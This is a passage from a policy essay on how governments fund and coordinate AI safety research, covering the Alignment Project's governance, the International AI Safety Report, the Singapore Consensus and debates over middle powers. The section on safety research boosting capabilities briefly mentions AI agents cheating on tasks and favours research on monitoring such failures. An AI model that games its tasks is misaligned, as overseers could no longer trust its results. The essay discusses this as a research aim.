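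Companies have some influence over the project, though less than one might expect from the money they give. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant does not affect the selection process, but the advisory board that guides the fund's research focus includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation won a grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but a larger project would need to publish how it handles each one.

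Recipients own whatever they invent, while the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right to others. The funders decide any limits on publication case by case, and projects with venture capital may face commercial restrictions. These publication terms are looser than CERN's duty to publish. A government that wanted guaranteed access to the results would have to ask for firmer terms.

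Recipients can also get credits for using companies' models, but the scheme does not promise access to a frontier model's weights. OpenAI says outsiders often struggle to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and sees more room for them in theoretical and exploratory work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models private, but its description fits the Yale and Stanford projects well. If a fund leaves the study of the newest models to the companies that make them, it cannot easily check those companies' claims.

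The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Is a shared fund a joint institution?

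The Alignment Project is much less of a joint institution than CERN. Britain's science ministry runs it through the AI Security Institute, and the foreign partners have no council where they could outvote Britain. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the institute, also allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

Canada coordinates its spending with Britain's but can still direct its money to researchers at home. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year, with a possible second year. CIFAR counts them as part of both its national research programme and the international one.

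This arrangement had the advantage of needing no treaty. The fund announced its grants less than seven months after its launch, while EFAI's founders had still not created a legal body a year after the Commission announced EFAI's predecessor. A partner that disagrees with a British decision can also fund something else. But no partner has promised decades of money, and researchers who need a permanent post or a large computer cannot plan around a second round of grants that may never happen.

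Britain could turn the fund into something closer to an institution by giving its partners a vote on a shared budget, with commitments for at least five years. It could then add a permanent laboratory with secure computers and negotiate access to companies' models on behalf of all the members. Each step would shift some control from Britain to Canada and Australia. Britain would also have to decide whether to invite China, since all three governments are close intelligence partners of the United States.

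### Convening without a laboratory

China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, partly because participation requires so little of any country. Governments commissioned the report at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio leads the work, AISI provides the secretariat, and about thirty states, including China, nominated experts to an advisory panel. The writers summarise existing research on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text, so a government cannot remove a finding that embarrasses its companies.

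A report of this kind needs no access to secret models and can give rival governments the same account of the evidence, but it cannot supply evidence that companies have not released. Taking part still has political drawbacks. The United States contributed to the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference where researchers from American companies and Chinese institutions, among others, drew up the Singapore Consensus. The document sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also covers subjects on which rivals gain by cooperating, as competing aircraft makers do when they share information about accidents. Singapore had no frontier laboratory or large research budget to offer. Europe could provide far more money for the research that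 such meetings recommend.

### When safety research makes AI stronger

Work on safety can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI then used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. This made the model safer and much more useful, and ChatGPT's commercial success intensified the race between companies.

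The same could happen with a method that stops AI agents from cheating on tasks. Users would be safer, but companies would also have more reliable agents to sell and could trust them with more of their AI research. A safety project could reduce this risk by favouring work that mainly helps people detect or contain failures, such as monitoring and better tests. It could also ask reviewers to estimate how each result would affect capabilities before publishing it. Their estimates would often be wrong, but companies already spend so much on capabilities that they would probably find many of the same improvements without the project.

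### Should middle powers pay for it?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates treat middle powers as a means of changing how American and Chinese companies develop AI. These advocates promote regulation and treaties that Leicht thinks cannot work, because a company that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. Leicht thinks the attempt also does harm, because Americans come to see AI safety as a European import and politicians in middle powers stop listening to people who seem to put a global mission before the national interest.

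Leicht mainly criticizes laws and treaties, but the argument extends to research. Leicht writes that "no middle power wants to bankroll tech that lets US AI development speed ahead," and would have safety advocates help these countries defend against criminals who use AI, protect livelihoods and develop defensive technology. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

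The Alignment Project is a partial counterexample, since three middle powers paid for research that American companies can use. But their ministers justified it much as Leicht recommends. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of economic resilience, and British ministers said greater trust would help people adopt AI. Leicht could also reply that £27 million, a fifth of it from OpenAI, is so little that the governments must not take the research very seriously.

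The politics have changed since Leicht published the essay in January 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories had said governments needed to intervene. Many leaders of middle powers evidently see influence over AI development as part of their national interest, but they may not be able to get it. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

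Schwab and colleagues tested part of Leicht's case by examining the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU none legally required a developer to have its model evaluated. That fits Leicht's view of how little these countries can impose. But Schwab and colleagues also argue that middle powers can build the practical arrangements for international agreements, even if they cannot write binding treaties for frontier companies. Some funders agree. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for projects that included using middle powers as independent evaluators and neutral parties.

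*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the world needs enforcement more than research, so a safety centre without enforcement powers would not change companies' incentives. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied could act on their own findings. But a regulator cannot enforce a safety standard until someone has worked out how to test for it. The EU's AI Office, for example, could adopt tests that an independent laboratory had developed.
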